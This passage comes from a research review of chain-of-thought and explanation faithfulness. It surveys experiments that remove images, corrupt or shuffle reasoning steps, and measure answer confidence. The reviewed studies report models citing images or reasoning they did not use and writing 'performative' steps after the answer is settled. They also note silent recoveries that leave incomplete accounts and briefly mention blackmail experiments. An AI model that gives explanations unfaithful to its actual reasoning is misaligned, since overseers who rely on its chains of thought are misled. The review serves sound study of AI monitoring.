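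These rates are probably too high. Another model judged the responses, and in a check of 420 of them, human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its positive verdicts. The rates also depend on the prompt. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its overall rate from 45% to 90%.

Ahmed and colleagues propose that a model without a usable image behaves as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question:

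p(answer | question, no image) ≈ Σ p(answer | question, v) · p(v | question),

where the sum runs over possible images v. The same idea could apply to shuffled frames, with likely orders in place of likely images. It is an assumption in their theory, not something they observed inside a model.

Their training experiments fit the idea that models rarely learn to report missing evidence. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right image raised the rate to 96%. Adding examples with blank and wrong images, where the correct response was to refuse, lowered it to 6%, but the model then also refused 22% of questions with the right image. Researchers also trained RoBERTa to label shuffled text "invalid", and it learned to do so.

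*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the same explanation could come from two different processes. A model may answer from the question's wording and add visual details that played no part in its answer. Or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer from that. In the second case, the explanation would be false about the input but could still be faithful to how the model reached its answer. The paper presents this distinction as a hypothesis and doesn't test it by intervening inside a model.

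Their method is useful because it records both the answer and the wording. They called a response to a real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. But this can misclassify ordinary cases. If an X-ray shows clear lungs and the model would predict clear lungs without the image, it may write the same sentence whether or not it used the X-ray.

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model reason about one picture, then swapped in a similar picture with a different correct answer, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue its response. They did this with 800 pairs of pictures and 15 open models.

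Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the new picture, but 34.1% when that picture replaced an earlier one. After the swap, its continued reasoning was usually still based on the old picture. The two sets of pictures were about equally hard, so difficulty can't explain the drop. Models trained to reason at length did worse than their ordinary versions. The reasoning version of one 32-billion-parameter model lost 48.3 points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9.

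The sentence about checking the image was therefore not a reliable sign that the model had checked it. However, the researchers had inserted that sentence, and the earlier reasoning was still in the text. That reasoning described the old picture, so it acted as a leftover cue. When a new user message asked the same 235-billion-parameter model to look again, its accuracy rose to 85.4%, even with the old reasoning in place. This shows that the model could use the new picture, though it mostly didn't while continuing its own text.

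*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports a related result for models that include pieces of images in their reasoning. Altering those pieces barely changed the answers, while altering the text changed them considerably.

### What shuffling studies rarely record

These studies remove or replace an image, which is more drastic than rearranging it. A model that describes an X-ray it wasn't given may well also describe an order that shuffling has destroyed, but this has to be measured separately. Few studies appear to score both answers and explanations on shuffled words, frames or patches. Such studies might reveal more cases like the one from Xue and colleagues, in which a model described a video as "unwrapping" whether it was played forward or backward. A single clip doesn't show how often this happens.

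This limits what the shuffling results show about stated reasons. When a video model keeps its answer on shuffled frames, its explanation may or may not still cite the order of events, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. Many of the word-order results can't be used to test stated reasons at all, because the RoBERTa models that kept their labels on shuffled sentences produced only labels.

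## Corrupting one step of a chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought and reads it before answering, so the chain is both an explanation and part of the input. A tester can change a step the model gave as a reason and see whether the answer changes. The other steps keep their wording and order, but the changed one no longer follows from the question.

Experiments of this kind seem to give conflicting results. In some, models recover from a false step and reach the right answer, which suggests that the step didn't matter. In others, a similar false step removes nearly all of a model's confidence in the right answer. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the model can keep reasoning before it answers.

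### Four ways to damage a chain

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that much later work builds on. The researchers used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long, and the researchers then asked for its answer in a new message.

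| Change to the chain | What it tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut it short | whether the answer was already settled | varied widely between tasks |
| Insert a mistake and let the model write the rest | whether the answer depends on what the steps state | varied in the same way |
| Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | whether the exact wording carries hidden information | accuracy hardly changed |
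| Replace it with rows of dots | whether extra computation alone helps | no gain in accuracy |

They scored the first two tests from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer stayed the same wherever they cut the chain or put the mistake.

| Task | Cutting short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
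| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy the model almost always gave the answer it would have given without a chain, whereas on AQuA the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. A chain can also influence answers without improving them. On LogiQA the scores for influence were fairly high, but accuracy rose by only one point.

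In one of their examples, a problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model clearly used the false step, but a tester looking only for an answer of 6% would have missed this. Where possible, the options should include the result that the false step implies.

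The test with dots is easy to misuse. Lanham and colleagues used it to check whether models do helpful hidden computation while producing filler, and found no sign that they do. Later work also uses it to score individual chains. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that counts a chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same when three dots replace it, but an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the chain.

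### Letting the model continue after an error

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) extended the mistake test. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step at a point a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, and deleted everything after it. The model then continued from the false step to a final answer.

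In the worked example, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. In the model's original step, she buys 3 apples and has 5 + 3 = 8, while in the altered step she buys 7 and has 5 + 7 = 12. The model can respond to the altered step in three ways.

| How the model continues | Label |
| --- | --- |
| "So she has 8 apples total." | bypass |
| "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7." It then gets 8. | self-correction |
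| "She now has 12 apples." | error propagation |

In a bypass, the model reaches its original answer without mentioning the false step. In a self-correction, it points out the error. In error propagation, it reasons from the error and reaches a wrong answer.

The false step implies the answer 12, so that answer would meet the flip-to-target criterion. Jia and Mu's label is looser, because any wrong answer, including 9, counts as error propagation. To check that models were using the false step, Jia and Mu measured how much of its new wording reappeared in the continuation. On school mathematics problems, an average of 38% reappeared in cases of error propagation and 27% in cases of bypass. The difference was in the same direction on their other two benchmarks but was only one or two percentage points.

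They argue that having the model continue the same text prevents it from working the problem out again, as it might if asked for the answer in a new message. But the model can still read the question while it continues, and it quotes the question when it corrects itself in the apples example. It can therefore redo the sum in either case.

### Harder tasks and more relevant errors

The main results are for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions on many subjects, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks.

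| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before any change | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

The model followed false steps more often on benchmarks it found harder, but the type of error also differed between benchmarks. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators on GSM8K, while on the other benchmarks they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore also tested false statements on GSM8K and changed numbers and operators on a hard task, BBH's arithmetic problems.

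| Error propagation | GSM8K | BBH arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error spread more often on the harder task. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error, and a regression on 28,584 continuations attributed 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty. That figure overstates how well the regression separates the two factors, because its hardest level contained only numerical errors. In the table, the type of error also made a 46-point difference on BBH arithmetic. False statements spread less there than on BBH as a whole (18.6% against 40.9%), which difficulty alone can't explain. An error probably spreads only if it affects something the model still needs to compute.

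MMLU gives better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the question format and the kinds of error were the same throughout. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% on questions about global facts. In college mathematics, accuracy was only 36% and error propagation was 52.2%. Part of this rise could come from lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that scores 36% must have guessed many of its right answers, and almost any disturbance could turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the original step, as a control, would show how large this effect is.

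Training also affects how often a model follows the false step. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B followed it in 12.4% of cases on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed it in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases on the same benchmarks, although it was less accurate than the other two models on GSM8K and BBH.

### Deciding what counts as a bypass

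Jia and Mu used simple rules to label the clear cases and another language model, Claude Haiku, to label the rest. They tested four versions of the judge's instructions on the 15,336 continuations that ended in a right answer. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The same text could count as bypass or self-correction, depending on whether the instructions required an explicit mention of the error.

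The share of error propagation stayed the same in all four versions because the researchers didn't ask the judge to reconsider those cases. Independent evidence comes from two people who labelled 500 continuations and agreed every time on whether a case was error propagation. Their final labels matched the study's on this distinction in 96.2% of cases, but on all three categories in only 76.0%. In most of the mismatches, both people chose bypass where the study's label was self-correction.

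The human labels also suggest that the 40.9% for BBH is too high. In a random sample of 60 continuations from the three benchmarks, human labelers found error propagation in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. Some BBH answers are words or option letters, and the automatic scoring had marked correct ones as wrong. Error propagation in the human labels still rose from 0% on GSM8K to 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH.

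For most purposes, it is safer to report only whether the answer became wrong and whether it became the answer the false step implies. A tester who needs to separate bypass from self-correction should publish the judge's instructions and check a sample by hand.

Label quality also affected the results when Jia and Mu trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from Gemma's internal values how it would respond to a false step. With labels from an early set of keyword rules, a probe identified the three categories with 99.9% accuracy. With the judge's labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%, because the first labels had largely reflected which kind of error they had inserted. A probe for bypass alone reached 79.4%, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common label.

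They also tried to change the model's behaviour by taking patterns that the probes had found and adding them to the model's internal values. Adding a single pattern had no clear effect. Adding a combination of eight, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. The probes therefore show that the internal values contain information about the coming response, but the patterns mostly didn't control that response.

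### Measuring lost confidence

A false step can weaken a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with a score called NLDD, for Normalized Logit Difference Decay. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The researchers corrupt a step, delete the steps after it, and look at the logits for the answer. The correct answer's lead is

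lead = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S,

where S is the typical spread of the model's logits on intact chains. The score is the percentage of the lead that disappears:

NLDD = 100 × (lead_clean − lead_corrupted) / |lead_clean|.

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it falls to 0, so that a wrong token is tied with the correct one, NLDD is 100. If the lead grows from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50. Ye and colleagues include S to make models comparable, but S is the same constant in both leads and cancels out, so the comparison between models depends entirely on dividing by the clean lead.

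They tested three models on GSM8K and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems about invented categories such as "wumpus", using 100 problems from each that the model had answered correctly. (They also used a bracket-matching task, on which the models did poorly.)

| Model | NLDD on PrOntoQA | NLDD on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

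Gemma was 99.0% accurate on PrOntoQA, yet corrupting a step increased the correct answer's lead by about half. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that the model's answer doesn't functionally depend on its chain of thought. The negative score shows that the original steps weren't supporting the answer in the usual way. But the chain does influence the output, because corrupting a step changed the lead.

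The corruption might also favour the right answer. One of the paper's examples changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer is "False", the added negation could push the model towards it. A tester could check for this by comparing NLDD on questions whose answer is "True" with NLDD on questions whose answer is "False".

Ye and colleagues also report that late steps matter little. They call the position with the highest average NLDD the "reasoning horizon", place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and suggest that models could do without most of what follows. But the results vary by task. In the 16-step PrOntoQA chains, NLDD peaked at step 16 for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to discard. Deleting the rest of the chain also makes positions hard to compare, since a late corruption leaves more correct steps in place. Ye and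 colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

### One model, one benchmark, two results

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, inserted arithmetic errors and used only problems that the model had originally solved.

| | Jia and Mu's test | Ye and colleagues' test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the false step | the model writes the remaining steps | the model answers at once |
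| What the researchers measure | whether the final answer is right | the correct answer's lead |
| Result | 79.7% bypass, 7.8% self-correction, 12.4% error propagation | 96.7% of the lead disappears |

In the first result, the model reached the right answer in 87.5% of cases despite the error. In the second, the error left the right answer with almost no advantage. Gemma-2-9B shows a milder contrast, with 94.5% bypass and an NLDD of 61.5.

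The difference in read-out probably explains the difference in results, but this is an inference, since neither study tried both read-outs on the same problems. Suppose the apples problem goes on to say that she gives 2 apples away. A model that can continue from "5 + 7 = 12" may look back at the question, recompute 8, subtract 2 and answer 6. A model that has to answer immediately must do all of this without writing anything, and the only total in the text is 12. Both results could then be correct, because the false step would do a lot of damage at first and further reasoning would repair most of it.

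The NLDD score may also reflect more than the effect of the error. Ye and colleagues cut the corrupted chain after the changed step, but don't say whether they cut the clean chain at the same place. They require the two versions to differ by no more than two tokens, which would fit a matching cut, but this limit may apply only to the changed step. If the clean chain was complete, the score combines the effect of the error with the effect of the missing steps. In the longer apples problem, a model given only "5 + 3 = 8" may also have low confidence in the final answer, even though that step is correct.

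A tester can separate these effects by cutting the original chain at the same place and trying both read-outs. Suppose accuracy is as follows.

| What the model receives | Answer at once | Continue first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The complete original chain | 100% | – |
| The original chain, cut after the step | 40% | 98% |
| The chain with a false step, cut after it | 10% | 88% |

When the model answers at once, it scores 90 points lower with the corrupted chain than with the complete one. The missing steps account for 60 of those points and the error for 30. When the model continues the chain before answering, the error lowers the score by 10 points. The read-out therefore changes the effect of the error from 30 points to 10, which is a real difference but much smaller than the one between 90 and 10.

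An immediate read-out can also mislead because the last steps of a chain usually state the answer, and a model reading the finished chain may simply copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by giving models finished GSM8K chains in which the reasoning, the final line ("The answer is ..."), or both were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba.

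| | Right answer in the final line | Wrong answer in the final line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Wrong reasoning lowered the model's accuracy by only 5 points when the final line was right, but a wrong final line lowered it by 60 points even when all the reasoning was right. The final line's effect can also make it look as if the important reasoning happens at the end of a chain. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each chain, accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. After Garcia removed the final line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

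Larger models seem less prone to this copying. Qwen 2.5-32B still gave the right answer 94% of the time when correct reasoning ended in a wrong final line. But for an 8-billion-parameter model like Llama, copying may well explain part of the high NLDD. If the clean chains were complete, they contained the answer, and the corrupted chains usually didn't. NLDD also uses only the first token of a GSM8K answer. If a model splits numbers into digits, an error that turns 30 into 32 leaves the first token unchanged, which would lower the NLDD.

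### When recovery is good reasoning

An 80% bypass rate doesn't prove that the chain has no effect on the answer. A person who copies "7" from their notes, then looks at the question again and sees "3", should answer 8. A model that does the same is reasoning well, and its recovery doesn't show that it ignored the step "5 + 3 = 8" in its original chain.

At least three processes can produce a bypass. The model may have computed the answer before it reached the step, in which case the step didn't affect the answer. It may have returned to the question and recomputed the total. Or it may have detected that the false step didn't fit, perhaps because the sentence was unlike its own writing, and discarded it. The blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues showed that models often disregard sentences they didn't write. Only the first process would contradict the claim that the model originally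 used the step.

Recomputation is less likely in a task where it takes a lot of work. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave models four lettered items in four boxes and a list of up to 24 swaps. After each swap, the model wrote down the full arrangement. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a different but equally possible one and let the model continue. The question still contained everything needed to correct the arrangement, but the model would have had to repeat all the earlier swaps.

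This design suits the flip-to-target criterion because applying the remaining swaps to the false arrangement gives exactly one of the 24 possible final arrangements. Llama-3.1-8B reached that arrangement in about 72% of cases and returned to the correct one in only 2%. In most of the other cases, it gave another wrong arrangement or no readable answer.

Llama recovered from most false steps in school mathematics but almost never did so here. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that Llama recovers when it can easily recompute a result, and otherwise relies on what it has written. Xin explains recovery from arithmetic errors in the same way, since an error in a mathematical chain usually contradicts something in the problem.

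The difference between tasks may also explain why studies disagree about larger models. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of their eight tasks, the chain changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. In Xin's experiment, by contrast, Qwen3 models followed the false arrangement in 16% to 18% of cases at the smallest size and in at least 97% at 14 billion parameters. Larger models can answer more of the ordinary questions without a chain. But none of Xin's models could work out four or more swaps without writing them down, and the larger ones continued more accurately from whatever arrangement they had read.

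A tester should therefore measure how well the model answers without a chain of thought before interpreting its recovery from a false step. If the model answers correctly from the question alone, its recovery is weak evidence of how it used the chain. If it can't, but still recovers, it probably reaches the answer through the steps it writes after the error.

A silent recovery affects how far a reader can trust the new chain. The chain contains the false step that she has 12 apples and then the conclusion that she has 8, with no explanation of the change, so it is an incomplete account of how the model got from the false step to its answer. This matters when a false step comes from outside, for example from a faulty search tool, and someone reads the chain to check whether the model was misled.

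### Steps written after the answer is settled

The effect of an error also depends on its position in the chain. Across Jia and Mu's three benchmarks, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed early in the chain, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those near the end. Part of this decline may occur because a late error has fewer remaining steps to affect. The model's answer may also be fixed by then, so that later steps no longer influence it.

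In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in nine models. After each written step, they used the model's internal values to estimate the probability that it would give the correct answer, and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two often disagreed. In the most common kind of disagreement, the estimated probability hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning.

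They then tested whether these steps mattered. Replacing their text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. Cutting the chain at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The cutting comparison is weaker evidence, because a random cut may fall earlier, before the model has done the necessary work. The estimate also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer will look undecided.

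These findings support Ye and colleagues' view that some steps have little effect on the answer, but not the idea that the whole chain has no effect. If a model settles on its answer at step 7 of 10, the first six steps may have led it there. Corrupting step 9 would leave the answer unchanged, while corrupting step 3 might change it. A tester who corrupts only one step per chain should vary the step's position across chains and report the results for each position separately.

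## Reordering the steps of a chain of thought

Reordering the steps of a chain of thought changes their sequence but keeps every statement, whereas corrupting a step changes what the chain states. Reordering is therefore closer to shuffling words or frames. It also seems a natural way to test an explanation that refers to an order, such as "I added the apples first and then subtracted".

Two studies of reordering found different effects, perhaps because they tested different abilities. In one, a model trained on chains with shuffled steps did no better at mathematics than before the training. In the other, models that read finished chains with shuffled lines answered almost as accurately as when the lines were in order. Training on chains tests whether a model can learn to write reasoning from them, while reading a finished chain may only require finding the answer in it.

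### Learning from shuffled chains

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains of thought that had reached the right answer, all generated by the reasoning model QwQ. Another model split each chain into steps at the points where QwQ began checking its work or trying another approach. The researchers altered the chains in several ways, leaving the written-up solution at the end of each one intact, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on each version.

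| Training chains | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Chains that reached a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

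Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit of training, while corrupting half the digits lowered the score by about 2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The result for fully corrupted digits shows that this conclusion is overstated. The amount of damage done by corrupting half the digits also can't be compared with that done by shuffling all the steps, because the two have no common scale.

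The 2-point drop is too small to interpret. When the researchers removed a fifth of the expressions such as "wait", accuracy fell by 4.0 points, but when they removed all of them, it fell by only 3.3, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The evidence that shuffling lowers accuracy is stronger. On MATH-500, the largest benchmark of known size (500 problems), the model scored 81.8% after training on shuffled steps, compared with 89.2% after normal training and 84.8% before either kind of training.

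Order matters here because a model learns during training to predict each part of the chain from the question and the text before it. In the apples problem, "5 + 3 = 8" normally comes before "8 − 2 = 6", so the model can learn to get the 8 from the earlier step. If "8 − 2 = 6" comes first, the model has to produce the 8 before writing the sum that gives it.

Over 92% of the responses from models trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", though there was nothing yet to reconsider. This is probably because most steps in the training chains began where QwQ changed course, and shuffling had put one of these steps first. The models also referred to calculations they hadn't made.

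Some steps can change places without harm, because neither needs the other's result. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, measured this by working out which steps depend on which and calculating

freedom = number of valid orders / n!,

where n is the number of steps and n! is the number of possible orders. If each of three steps needs the one before it, only one of the six orders is valid, and the score is 0.17. If no step needs another, the score is 1, and shuffling leaves the logic intact.

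They fine-tuned three models on logic problems and added reordered copies of the chains to the training data. Copies in a valid order raised each model's average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Randomly ordered copies usually helped less, most clearly on FOLIO, a benchmark where half the chains scored below 0.1 for freedom. On FOLIO problems with shuffled premises, Llama-3-8B scored 7.6 points lower when trained with random orders than with valid ones. The gap was only 0.5 points when the premises weren't shuffled.

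A tester should calculate this score before shuffling any chain. If the score is close to 1, an unchanged answer is not evidence against the claim that the model followed the logic of the steps.

*Shuffled OPSD* (2026) studies another kind of training, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given a reference solution. It reports that shuffling the problem's text improved learning at three model sizes, but the reference solution was more useful in its original order.

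### Reading an answer from shuffled lines

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* tested three large open models on finished chains of thought that the models had written. The researchers shuffled the lines of each chain and added a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer at once. The table shows accuracy before and after shuffling.

| Benchmark | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
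| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.0% → 78.0% | 91.3% → 90.9% | 88.7% → 89.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 58.1% → 55.6% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 78.8% → 78.8% |
| CodeElo (programming) | 55.9% → 46.3% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 63.5% → 61.0% |

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than 0.5 points in mathematics, but in programming OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9. The paper's summary is therefore wrong to say that the loss is below 0.5 points across all models and all three domains. The paper also attributes the models' tolerance of shuffling to pretraining, because a version of OLMo without instruction tuning did equally well on shuffled AIME chains. But on programming, shuffling lowered that version's score from 53.2% to 37.9%.

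The form of the answer may explain why shuffling affects mathematics and programming differently. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, which fits on one line and stays intact when the lines are shuffled. A program takes many lines in a particular order, so shuffling the chain also scrambles any draft of the program in it.

One of the paper's examples shows how easy the mathematical version can be. The problem asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97", and the answer is 70. The chain gives 70 as the answer on seven different lines, so a model can copy it from any of them, whatever their order.

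Other evidence suggests that immediate answers to AIME problems depend heavily on such copying. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small models growing portions of chains of thought written by stronger models. When the small models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the portion included the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.

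The pattern depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the chain had stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to what the small models already knew. The effect of shuffling on AIME therefore can't be assumed to hold for reasoning in general.

The results from training and reading are compatible because a model can see every step when it reads a chain, but only the earlier steps when it writes one. For example, "The answer is 6. 8 − 2 = 6. 5 + 3 = 8." is easy to read, but to write it in that order, a model would have to know the answer before writing either calculation. The models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* could have relied on the order of their steps when they wrote the chains, even though they didn't need it to read them. If a model explains that it added before it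 subtracted, an unchanged answer on the shuffled chain is hardly evidence against that explanation.

### What order is worth when other cues are gone

In the same study, the researchers also shuffled chains after removing the question, masking the correct answer wherever it appeared, or masking all the letters in the chain but leaving the numbers and symbols visible ("prose" in the table). These tests used GPT-OSS on AIME.

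| Question | Prose | Answer in the chain | Lines in order | Lines shuffled | Cost of shuffling (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shown | shown | shown | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.4 |
| shown | masked | shown | 96.0% | 90.6% | 5.4 |
| shown | shown | masked | 73.3% | 71.3% | 2.0 |
| shown | masked | masked | 68.1% | 51.8% | 16.3 |
| removed | shown | shown | 89.3% | 91.3% | −2.0 |
| removed | masked | shown | 92.8% | 54.0% | 38.8 |
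| removed | shown | masked | 63.7% | 65.7% | −2.0 |
| removed | masked | masked | 18.8% | 3.6% | 15.2 |

With the prose masked, shuffling the steps lowered the score by 5.4 points when the answer was visible and by 16.3 when it wasn't. With the answer visible but the question also removed, shuffling lowered it by 38.8 points. Shuffling complete chains lowered it by only 0.4 points, so a tester who ran only that test might have concluded that the model made no use of order.

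Masking the prose, removing the question and shuffling the lines each remove information. Any two of them together left accuracy above 90% as long as the answer was visible, but all three reduced it to 54.0%. The information was clearly redundant, since the model could do without the order of the lines when it had either the prose or the question, but not when it had neither.

The result also makes unfamiliar input a less likely explanation. Shuffled chains of masked text look very strange, yet the model still scored 90.6% on them when it had the question. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because unfamiliar input could do more harm when the question is missing.

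The 38.8 points may come from the model using position to find the answer, rather than following the logic from step to step. Without the question or any words, the model has few clues to which of the many numbers is the answer, and in an ordered chain the answer usually comes near the end. Garcia's experiments with wrong final lines showed how much weight a small model can give to the end of a chain.

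The 16.3-point drop is better evidence that the order of the steps matters, because the answer was masked and the model couldn't copy it. But the model may have used position to find the last calculation, such as "21 + 49 =", and then worked out the result. To separate these possibilities, a tester could shuffle all but the last few lines. If accuracy still fell, the position of the final lines couldn't be the cause.

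The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because the 300 chains come from only 30 problems, ten chains for each. A few problems could account for a drop of 5 points, but hardly for one of 38.8. Deleting the letters instead of masking them gave a similar pattern, with shuffling leading to a drop of 6.7 points when the answer was visible and 12.0 when it wasn't.

A test with false answers also suggests that order helps a little. The researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% on ordered chains but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% on chains with shuffled lines. The original order may have helped the model identify the true conclusion, though the fall is small enough to leave some doubt.

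The paper concludes from this test that the model doesn't simply choose the most frequent answer, which seems right. It also proposes that the calculations in a chain work together to point to the correct answer and suppress false ones. The test is weak evidence for that, because the false answer was 123 in every problem and had no connection with the working. In the example about bases, 49 or 56 would be harder to reject, since both numbers appear in the calculations.

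### Preventing the model from solving the problem again

When a test corrupts a step, letting the model continue shows how it handles the error. But letting it continue confounds a test of whether a shuffled chain still conveys the answer, because the model may solve the problem again without using the chain. The results without any chain show how large this effect can be.

| Model and benchmark, with no chain | Answer at once | Continue first |
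| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, AIME | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, AIME | 0.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, CodeElo | 7.6% | 49.0% |

If DeepSeek scored 46.3% on shuffled chains when it was free to continue reasoning, the chains might have contributed nothing to that score. On CodeElo, OLMo scored 55.2% when it had its complete chain and could continue reasoning, only 6.2 points more than without a chain, so there was little benefit for shuffling to remove. Requiring an immediate answer avoids this problem, so the researchers did that for their main results.

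An immediate answer has the opposite weakness, because the model may just copy it from the chain. To test whether order helps a model reason further, a tester could cut each chain before it first states the answer, shuffle the remaining steps and let the model continue. The tester would compare the results with those from the same cut chain in its original order, and would also run the model without any chain to see how often it can solve the problem by itself. Cheng and colleagues found that models can often reach the answer from such incomplete chains, so accuracy should have room to fall when the steps are shuffled.

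### Measuring how probable the answer remains

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, measure how much less probable a model's answer becomes after shuffling, and argue that reordering is a cleaner intervention than deleting steps, which removes information, or inserting errors, which adds it. Their score for a chain is

score = L(original) − average of L(shuffled),

where L is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's original answer. If L falls from −0.1 to −0.6, the score is 0.5. They average over two shuffles and try to avoid any that stay close to the original order.

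To show that other measures react too much to content, Yu and colleagues varied where in a chain they inserted a sentence that revealed the answer. A score based on cutting the chain short ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, one based on inserting mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their score, based on reordering, ranged from 0.07 to 0.12. But the highest value of their score was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for the score based on mistakes, so their score varied slightly more in relative terms. This comparison doesn't clearly show that reordering is better.

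A high score could also occur just because a shuffled chain is strange, so the test needs a matched control, a reordering that moves the steps about as far but keeps each step after the ones it depends on. A tester can make one with the method of He and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B using both their score and correct answers as rewards. On five sets of unseen logic problems and games, the model scored 46.8%, compared with 41.8% when they rewarded only correct answers. It also more often stated that a hint in the question had influenced its answer. However, it followed hints more often and declined fewer of the questions it should have refused. As with the models trained to respond to reversed videos, a high score after this training is weak evidence of better reasoning.

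### Choosing answers by confidence

Some systems generate several chains for a question and keep the one the model was most confident in. A common measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the chain's tokens. People may take high confidence as a sign that the reasoning is sound. If it is, breaking the links between steps should change which chains the system selects.

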